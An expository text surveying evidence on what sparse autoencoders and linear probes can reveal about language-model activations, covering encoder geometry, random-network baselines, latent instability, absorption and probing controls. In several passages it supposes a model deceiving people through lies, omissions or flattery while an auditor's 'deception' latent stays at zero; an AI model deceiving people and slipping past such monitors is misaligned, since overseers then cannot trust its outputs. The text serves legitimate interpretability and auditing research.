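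A sparse autoencoder computes its latents from a linear projection of the activation, so training can choose only among the codes that this projection allows, whereas true sparse coding could choose any sparse list. The projection also fixes the shape of the region in which each latent is active. A ReLU latent is active when its weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus its offset, is above zero. The boundary of that region is flat, and the latent is active everywhere on one side of it, however far away. Training can tilt and shift the boundary but can't bend it. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat.

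A TopK latent is active only when its score is among the k highest. If there are no offsets, doubling the length of an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. So only the activation's direction determines whether the latent is active, and its active region is made up of wedges that start at the origin and widen outward.

People want each latent to stand for one concept, so its region should contain that concept's activations and no others. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this requires concepts to be *linearly separable*, meaning a flat boundary can separate each one from all the rest. TopK requires concepts to be separable by angle. It also requires them to have the same number of dimensions, because a fixed k gives every concept the same number of latents, whether it varies in one way or fifty.

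Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder's design determines what it can find. In their shorter account, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they say that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the limits set by that design. This is too strong for ReLU, because some half of the space always contains the concept, so a latent can be active on it, though it will also be active on other things.

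They also give the weekday circle as an example of a concept that isn't linearly separable. This is true of the seven days as a group, because no straight cut can separate them all from an activation at the center of the ring. But a straight cut can separate any single day from the other six, because no day lies between the others.

Zhang and colleagues give the exact condition. One ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's *convex hull*, the smallest region with no dents or holes that contains all its points, doesn't touch the convex hull of all other points. If a user instead reads several latents together and counts the concept as present only when all of them are active, each latent can rule out a different group of other points. The requirement is then only that no other points lie inside the concept's hull or touch it. A concept surrounded on all sides can meet this second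 condition even though it fails the first. The limit that Hindupur and colleagues describe therefore applies mainly to reading latents one at a time.

### Experiments with concepts of the wrong shape

Hindupur and colleagues tested the claim about flat boundaries with six clusters of points, each representing a concept. They placed the clusters around the origin of a plane, 60 degrees apart, with three close in and three farther out. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones. The researchers trained autoencoders with 128 latents and used F1 to score how well individual latents matched each concept. F1 combines the share of the concept's points that activate the latent with the share of the latent's activations that belong to the concept, and equals 1 for a perfect match.

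ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. A boundary that includes an inner cluster and the two outer clusters beside it would score exactly 0.5. No straight boundary can score 1 on an inner cluster, but one that includes only one outer neighbor would score about 0.67 on the same layout, so training may be partly responsible for the 0.5 limit. TopK latents did fairly poorly on both kinds of cluster, although the best of them matched the outer cluster well. In theory, TopK should have been able to separate the clusters, because they all lie at different angles.

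Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test and also scored combinations of latents. For a surrounded concept, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. TopK rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. On real image and text data, 13 of 15 concepts got their best ReLU score from more than one latent. Across both designs, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single TopK latent. This is consistent with the geometry, since competition among latents gives a TopK region several boundaries.

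In their other experiment, Hindupur and colleagues tested how autoencoders handle clusters of different dimensions. They made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and the same total variance, and trained autoencoders with 512 latents. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster, for example, needed a k of at least 8. No single k suits all five clusters, because a k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster gives the 6-dimensional one about twenty times as many latents as it has dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU activated more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained 80% of the variance for nearly all the clusters across a range of settings.

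Hindupur and colleagues chose these artificial clusters to violate the assumptions, but they also found milder versions of both problems in trained networks. In a small transformer that had learned a made-up grammar, the parts of speech had different dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each to reach the same accuracy. ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched some parts of speech better than others, and the same was true of classes in an image model. In all these tests, each input belonged to exactly one concept. Hindupur and colleagues say that their general argument still applies when concepts overlap, but they did not test this, and most activations in a language model contain many concepts at once.

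### Separating concepts by distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, to avoid both problems. Each latent has a *prototype*, a point in activation space, and the encoder scores latents by how close the activation is to their prototypes. It then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The number of nonzero entries can vary, so different concepts can use different numbers of latents. Each latent is active in a region around its prototype, bounded on all sides by competition from other prototypes, so a latent can pick out an inner cluster.

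SpaDE latents scored an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. With one setting, the number of active latents nearly matched the dimension of each of the five clusters. SpaDE also had the best-matched latents for the parts of speech and for all ten image classes. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim SpaDE is the best design in general. It assumes that concepts lie some distance apart, and if the settings are too sparse, it can split one concept among several latents.

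Bhalla and colleagues point out a more serious difficulty for language models. If the strengths must add up to 1, the reconstruction is an average of prototypes, so each prototype must resemble a whole activation rather than one of its parts. Suppose a network adds one of seven weekday vectors to one of ten topic vectors. An autoencoder with ordinary directions needs 17 latents, one for each vector. SpaDE needs up to 70 prototypes, one for each combination, and none of them stands for "Monday" alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when a network adds points from two shapes in perpendicular subspaces, and the second shape never passes near zero, no prototype can lie close to the first.

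Their results on a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, support the same conclusion. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance in its activations, while the direction-based autoencoders explained at least 84%. SpaDE doesn't assume linear separability, but it also lacks the additive structure that lets a small dictionary describe many combinations.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

The sparsity penalty affects the learned dictionary as well as the encoder. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, as in the last section, and that two dictionaries can both reconstruct those points perfectly.

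The first has seven latents, one pointing at each day. Each day activates only its own latent, with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 1. A ReLU encoder can produce this code by multiplying the input's projection onto each latent's direction by 2.66 and subtracting 1.66. The result is 1 for the matching day, 0 for its two neighbors and negative for the rest, which the ReLU sets to 0.

The second dictionary has three latents, 120 degrees apart, with the first pointing at Monday. Three is the fewest that can reach every point on the circle when strengths can't be negative. Reconstructing Monday still takes a total strength of 1. Tuesday lies 51.4 degrees from the first latent and 68.6 degrees from the second, so reconstructing it takes strengths of 1.075 and 0.903, for a total of 1.98. The total is also 1.98 for Sunday. It is 1.80 for Thursday and Friday, and 1.47 for Wednesday and Saturday.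 The average over the week is 1.64.

These are the lowest totals that a perfect search could find, and a one-layer encoder can't produce all of the codes that reach them. It can produce a three-latent code with a total of 2 for every day. So sparse coding and a sparse autoencoder differ even in this small case.

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with seven latents. A penalty on the number of active latents also favors that dictionary, since the second one needs two latents for every day but Monday. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but its k active latents have to represent everything in the text, so using only one for the day leaves more for the rest. The four extra latents don't increase the loss, although they take up places in a dictionary of fixed size.

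The finished dictionary has a separate latent with a clean label for each day of the week, just as it would for seven unrelated features. The cycle is still visible only in the angles between the latents' directions, which are smallest for neighboring days. Someone can reconstruct the circle by comparing all seven directions, but labeling latents by the texts that activate them doesn't involve this comparison.

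Finding seven latents also doesn't resolve the dispute over whether the weekday circle is continuous or made up of seven separate directions. If the training text mentions only seven days, the loss favors one latent per day in either case.

If the points do fill the circle, no number of latents is more natural than another. With n evenly spaced latents, the largest penalty for any point is 1/cos(180°/n), which is 2 for three latents, 1.11 for seven and 1.03 for fourteen. Each added latent lowers this penalty by less than the one before. The number of "features" the user finds then depends on the size of the dictionary and on how often the concept appears in the training text, and the network itself doesn't fix it.

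### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied how autoencoders treat such shapes in general. They assume that an activation is a sum of points on several manifolds, with ordinary one-dimensional features as the simplest case. They also distinguish several ways a group of latents can represent one manifold.

In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents is active for every point on the manifold, and their strengths serve as coordinates. The group needs only as many latents as the flat subspace containing the manifold has dimensions, which would be two for the weekday circle, or three if strengths can't be negative and the circle is centered on the origin. In *tiling*, different latents cover different parts of the manifold. The extreme form is *shattering*, where the parts hardly overlap, as with one latent per weekday. In *dilution*, several redundant latents are active at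 each point, the groups at nearby points overlap, and no small set of latents accounts for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture occurs under certain conditions, but the conditions are demanding. For a manifold in a plane, every pair of directions in the dictionary must have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/3, and neighboring latents in the weekday example have a similarity of 0.62. The proof also applies to an idealized search over the dictionary, not to a trained encoder.

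In the first experiment, TopK autoencoders were trained on artificial data in which each input was the sum of points on four of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when k was near 4. With a smaller k, the latents split the shapes up, and with a larger k, the latents became redundant. A user who chooses k for reconstruction accuracy therefore also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how the autoencoder will divide up curved concepts.

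For a realistic test, they trained five kinds of autoencoder on activations from Llama-3.1-8B over 500 million tokens, and examined how each represented colors, temperatures, ages, years, days of the week and other concepts. None achieved compact capture. The variance explained kept rising as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold needed, as expected under dilution. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Individual latents for days of the week favored particular days, and their regions had the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues had predicted, with wedges for TopK and flat boundaries for the L1 version.

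Bhalla and colleagues argue that autoencoders can capture manifolds, because an accurate reconstruction of the activations must preserve their shape. They say this information is spread over a group of latents, and people miss it when they interpret those latents one at a time. To support this argument, Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders trained on the same model. The latents' directions matched poorly between autoencoders, but their patterns of activity on inputs from a single manifold matched well.

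This reply seems right for the weekday example, where the seven latents rebuild the circle exactly. It is weaker for real autoencoders, because most of those in the study explained between 84% and 89% of the variance, and the argument doesn't cover any structure in the rest.

The user also has to find the group. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this didn't separate the latents for colors, days and temperature, since latents on opposite sides of a manifold can point in very different directions. They had more success with the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which records only whether each latent is on or off. It estimates a link between each pair of latents, positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active and for the influence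 of all the others. Captured manifolds produce positive links and shattered ones produce negative links, so both kinds stand out as groups. Once they had a group, they saw the manifold's shape most clearly by projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the group's directions.

The method recovered the temperature, color and political-bias manifolds without labels, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But in practice Bhalla and colleagues found dilution, which produces a mixture of positive and negative links that is hard to sort into groups. They call such after-the-fact grouping "a workaround, not a solution".

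The auditor with a "deception" latent must therefore also assume that it covers every form of deception. If the network represents deception on a manifold with several dimensions, her latent may cover only one part of it, such as outright false statements, while latents with less obvious labels cover misleading omissions or flattery. Her latent could then stay at zero while the model deceived someone, even if the autoencoder reconstructed every activation accurately.

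## Whether a sparse autoencoder shows when its assumptions fail

People usually judge a sparse autoencoder by a few scores. One is the share of activation variance it reconstructs. Another is how readable its latents are, which researchers measure by having a language model write a label for each latent and checking how well the label predicts when the latent is active. Benchmarks also test whether a single latent can detect a known concept, and whether editing latents changes the model's output as intended. If these scores stay about the same when one of the tool's assumptions is false, users can't detect the failure from them, and the assumption can go unexamined however many people use the tool.

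### Readable latents from an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so no latent in a sparse autoencoder trained on it can stand for a concept the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model inputs in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

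Another language model then labeled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used the labels to predict which tokens in new passages would activate each latent. In many settings, the labels worked about as well for the randomized models as for the trained ones, and the reconstruction scores were similar too. The control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as model size increased.

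One latent from an untrained model got a label about the word "papers", and the passages that activated it most did contain that word. This is probably because "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers pass on a recognizable version of it. The label correctly describes the text, but it isn't evidence that the network had learned anything about papers.

Readable latents show that some regularity in the input survives in the activations. This can happen without any learning, so readable latents don't confirm the theory behind sparse autoencoders. Sparse reconstruction is weak evidence of superposition for a similar reason. Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network, and autoencoders could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input contained superposed features. They suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure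 already in text or add some of their own, but leave open which matters more.

Heap and colleagues detected the failure with a different measurement, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while latents from randomized models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average readability score can't establish that autoencoders succeed on trained models, not that autoencoders fail on them.

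### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one baseline, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the decoder and each latent's threshold.

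The table gives BatchTopK results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that picks the most active latents across a batch of tokens. The probing score is the accuracy of detecting a concept from one latent. The editing test swaps latents between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the target attribute and at leaving the others unchanged.

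| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The readability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the near-random decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, and that the usual metrics therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

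"Match" is a bit strong. Guessing gives a probing score of 0.50, and an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail completely at changing the target but succeed completely at leaving the rest alone. Measured from that 0.5 baseline, the random decoder loses most of the trained autoencoder's advantage in editing. In the other layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish between autoencoders there. With three training runs per comparison, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

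A random decoder is a fairly weak test of readability and probing, because both depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and training could still adjust the encoder. A random encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of its latents had readability scores above 0.7.

The near-random decoder may have learned more than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 maximum to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These scores seem to depend on the learned directions much less than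 users would expect.

### Known features in synthetic data

An autoencoder may fail to find a network's features either because the theory is wrong and no complete set of sparse, additive directions exists, or because such a set exists but the training method is too poor to find it. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations using synthetic data, which they can construct so that the theory is true.

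Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

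The data was constructed to fit the theory, so a false theory can't explain the failures. The task was hard because, by the rough formula in the last section with its constant set to 1, identifying 20 active features out of 3,200 takes just over 100 dimensions, about as many as the data had. But TopK's success shows that the correct directions could be found. The other designs could still reconstruct the data fairly well because 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, even wrong ones, can be combined in many ways to get close to any point.

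In a more realistic version, some features appeared in 6% of samples and others in only about 3 per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. This matters to an auditor, who may care most about something the model does rarely. A user who saw only the 71% figure could not tell whether any features were missing, or which ones.

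It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The features in these tests were independent of one another, unlike real ones. The four designs ranked similarly on a separate benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again did best. But on Gemma-2-2B, randomized versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup. The experiment shows that poor training is enough to produce failures of this kind, but it doesn't show that the theory is true of real networks.

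### Different runs, different latents

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, but a researcher can train two autoencoders and compare them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the random starting weights changed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

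Sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, had 42% of their latents in common between training runs. The figure was only 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one run appeared in none of the others.

Someone with a single autoencoder can't tell which of its latents another training run would also learn. Latents shared between runs were easier to label on average, but many unshared latents had good labels too. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of longer words.

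The standard scores also reveal little about whether more training data would change the latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. But reconstruction and single-latent probing scores were already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data.

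Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents must converge as the data grow if four conditions hold: the runs share a training objective, their average losses approach the same limit, training gets close to the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The solution may well not be unique if the theory is wrong, and poor training may never get close to it. A mismatch between runs shows that some condition has failed, but not which one.

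Some evidence suggests that the differences come from training. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the many local optima of the loss function, and they found that longer training increased the overlap. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% agreement. These findings complicate the case for preferring TopK based on the synthetic results.

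Other evidence is harder to reconcile with a fixed list of features. If each run sampled from such a list, larger dictionaries should overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. A defender could answer that larger dictionaries include rarer features, which are harder to learn. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur between runs. We would expect this if the subspaces were real but the choice of directions within them were arbitrary, as could happen when autoencoders divide up a curved concept differently.

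Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

### Latents that absorb and split

Sometimes the training objective itself favors the wrong answer, so better optimization would not fix every problem. An example is *absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. An autoencoder may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent then stays at zero on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

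The sparsity penalty can make one latent absorb another feature's direction even if the theory is exactly right about how the network stores both features. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "lion" is their sum. If each latent points along its own feature's direction, reconstructing the activation takes both latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the "lion" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly on its own at strength 1.41. This lowers the penalty to 1.41 without enlarging the dictionary. A penalty on the number of active latents favors the same solution, because it uses one latent instead of two.

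The general latent's label still looks accurate, because almost everything that activates it does start with L. The latent fails by staying inactive on some tokens that start with L, and a user who reads only the passages that activate it will never see these failures.

Leask and colleagues raised a different problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. As Paulo and Belrose describe it, a second autoencoder applied to the latents of the first can break them down into more specific features. A latent in a small autoencoder may also *split* into several narrower latents in a larger autoencoder.

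Absorption is compatible with the theory, since the true features exist in the example and the objective hides one of them. Splitting is harder to classify. Human concepts form hierarchies, and "punctuation" isn't obviously a more correct unit than "comma" or "comma in a list". A network could represent all three as directions and still have no single correct dictionary for the autoencoder to find. Splitting is therefore evidence against a single definitive list of features, but much weaker evidence against linear representation.

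### Concepts that occur together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested autoencoders on real models with concepts they chose. They generated about 383,000 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often certain values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained several autoencoder designs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared the latents with the known labels.

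In a first check, a linear probe for each concept read it accurately from the activations and scored only at chance on the other concepts. The concepts were therefore linear in the sense that a linear probe could read them, so a failure of this kind of linearity can't explain what the autoencoders did.

Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe that combined latents kept improving noticeably until it used at least 10. Supervised probes isolated the concepts substantially better than autoencoders did. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation between two concepts rose above 0.5. A correlation in the training text can therefore damage a latent even if the theory is correct, and the autoencoder does not reveal that the correlation was there.

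The latents also looked more separate than they were. Adding to a single latent usually changed several concepts in the model's output, even when those concepts were uncorrelated in the training data. Different latents changed the activations in separate subspaces, so the side effects arose later in the network. The cat and happy example showed a similar difference between reading a concept and changing it. A user who had checked only that each latent responded to one concept would have wrongly expected that adding to the latent would change only that concept.

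### A test of the linear hypothesis on images

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) present their results on vision models as a challenge to the hypothesis itself. They trained three autoencoder designs on three image models and three image datasets, giving 27 combinations. To score the latents' readability, they divided each image into 16 patches and had a model caption every patch. A language model then inferred a latent's concept from the captions and predicted the latent's activity on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

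Every combination reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but average readability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Measures of readability, sparsity and dictionary structure mostly failed to correlate with one another as the researchers expected. In a survey of 16 participants, the automated scores correlated moderately with human ones, at 0.62 over 14 pictures, although the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

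This is good evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to readability, but weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Chiaburu and colleagues use a version of the hypothesis in which every direction matches a concept people can interpret. Lewis Smith pointed out that a network could use directions no person would recognize. Chiaburu and colleagues also acknowledge that poor captions or a weak language model could lower the scores, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the latent is unclear.

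The autoencoders may not have been a fair test either. In the simplest design, about half of the latents were active at once, so its codes were barely sparse. The most surprising correlation, between sparser codes and more heavily overlapping directions, largely reflects differences among just three designs. The experiment doesn't show whether a better-trained autoencoder would have found readable directions in the same networks.

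### Usefulness, and what defenders reply

A more practical test is whether autoencoders outperform simpler methods on a task. Korznikov and colleagues list several disappointing results, including a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues that they cite as evidence that autoencoders generalize poorly. The study compared autoencoders with simpler methods for sparse probing, where a classifier uses only a few latents. Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines were better for steering a model. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving autoencoder research lower priority. Smith, the critic of the strong form, was the first author.

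These results are a reason to choose other tools for such tasks, but they are weak evidence about the theory. A probe is trained on labeled examples of exactly the concept it has to detect, while an autoencoder is trained without any information about which concepts will matter. The probe could therefore perform better even if every latent matched a real feature. A laboratory deciding where to spend its effort doesn't need to know whether the theory or the training is at fault.

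Some defenders reply that the metrics are at fault. Korznikov and colleagues accept this about their own work, which they call a critique of evaluation and not a verdict on autoencoders. They suggest that if a new design clearly beat the random baselines, that would be stronger evidence that it learns real features. This seems right, and such comparisons take little enough compute to become routine. But it also means that most of the high scores reported without them are weaker evidence than they seemed.

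Another reply is that latents carry meaning in groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues tested probes that used five latents, and trained autoencoders beat the best random baseline by only 3% to 8%. Five may be too few, since Mueller and colleagues needed ten or more. But people mostly label and edit latents one at a time, and a defense based on groups doesn't justify that practice.

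The most promising reply is to use sparse autoencoders to look for new concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued for this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), and it fits the evidence fairly well. A researcher who already knows the concept can label examples and train a probe, which will probably work better. If she doesn't know what to look for, she has no examples to label, but a list of readable latents may suggest something she would not have thought of.

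Using a sparse autoencoder for discovery requires much weaker assumptions than using it to rule something out. Only some of the latents need to point to something real, because the researcher can check each one by other means and discard the bad ones. It doesn't matter much if another training run would have produced a different list, and training several autoencoders might even help. An autoencoder that recovers fewer than half of the features in data built to suit it may still turn up a form of deception that nobody had considered. But an auditor learns very little when a "deception" latent stays at zero, because the autoencoder may have missed the relevant feature.

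## What a linear probe assumes

An auditor who can collect labeled examples of deception can train a linear probe on them, without relying on a sparse autoencoder to have learned a latent for deception. The probe requires neither sparse features nor a complete list of features. Its assumptions depend on what the auditor concludes from a good score.

### The formula and its training

For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes

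p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the property is present. If the property has several values, such as parts of speech, the probe has a separate list of weights for each value. If it is a quantity, the probe leaves out σ and predicts w·h + b directly.

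To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on labeled inputs, saves the activations from one layer, and adjusts w and b to minimize the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others. For an example with the property, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher usually adds a penalty on large weights, and then tests the probe on examples it did not see in training.

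### Four conclusions from one score

If the probe labels 95% of new examples correctly, the auditor might conclude that the activations contain information about deception, that this information is linearly readable, that deception is a main part of what the activations represent, or that the network uses the information to produce its answers. The score supports some of these claims much better than others.

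The probe's score is good evidence that the information is present in the activations, provided that the deceptive and honest examples don't differ in some other way. This conclusion needs no theory about how networks store concepts, but it is weak, because the network computes its activations from the text, so whatever they reveal about the text was already there. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

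A low score doesn't show that the information is absent unless the network would have stored it linearly. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week on a circle, and a researcher trains a linear probe on that plane to recognize the days a gym class meets: Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The activation identifies the day, but a straight line can only separate a run of consecutive days from the rest, so the best possible probe classifies five of the seven correctly. To conclude from this score that the network doesn't represent the day, the researcher would have to assume the linear representation hypothesis.

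The probe directly tests whether a property is linearly readable, so the auditor doesn't have to assume the hypothesis beforehand. A good score is evidence for the hypothesis in the measurement sense, for this property and this kind of data.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the other two conclusions don't follow from it. A network could have a direction for deception that accounts for only 1% of the variation in its activations, or one that no later layer uses. Both conclusions need further experiments to establish.

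### Control tasks

Probing became popular between 2016 and 2019, when, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers compiled a rich catalogue of the information in network activations. Hewitt and Liang asked how much of this success came from the probes themselves. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labeled each word's part of speech. They then made a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only memorize them. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its *selectivity*.

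A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The more flexible probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its score was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy.

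A linear probe has less capacity than a nonlinear probe to learn the task by itself, however the network represents information. That is a reason to prefer linear probes even for someone who doubts the linear representation hypothesis. But a linear probe can still learn some of the task by itself, since its 71.2% accuracy on random tags is far above what guessing would give.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that random labels can't be encoded in the representation. Each label is chosen at random but depends only on the word, which the activations usually identify. A high control score may therefore reflect easy access to the word's identity as well as the probe's ability to memorize. Hewitt and Liang themselves suggested a similar explanation for why ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

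Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison scored higher than this control, so they were using information besides position.

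### Removing the information

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing that property and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the part of every activation that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label, then ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages.

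| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | BERT's accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries far better than chance, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part of speech made predictions much worse, but partly because it deleted as many as 585 directions.

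In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about 1 point, more than random removal did. So the network may use a property slightly in one setting and not at all in another.

If removing a property harms the network's performance more than the controls do, that is evidence that the network uses the property, whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true. The hypothesis matters when removal has no effect. The method removes only what linear probes can find, so the network could still be using a nonlinear encoding of the property. The auditor can conclude that the network doesn't use the property only after ruling this out.

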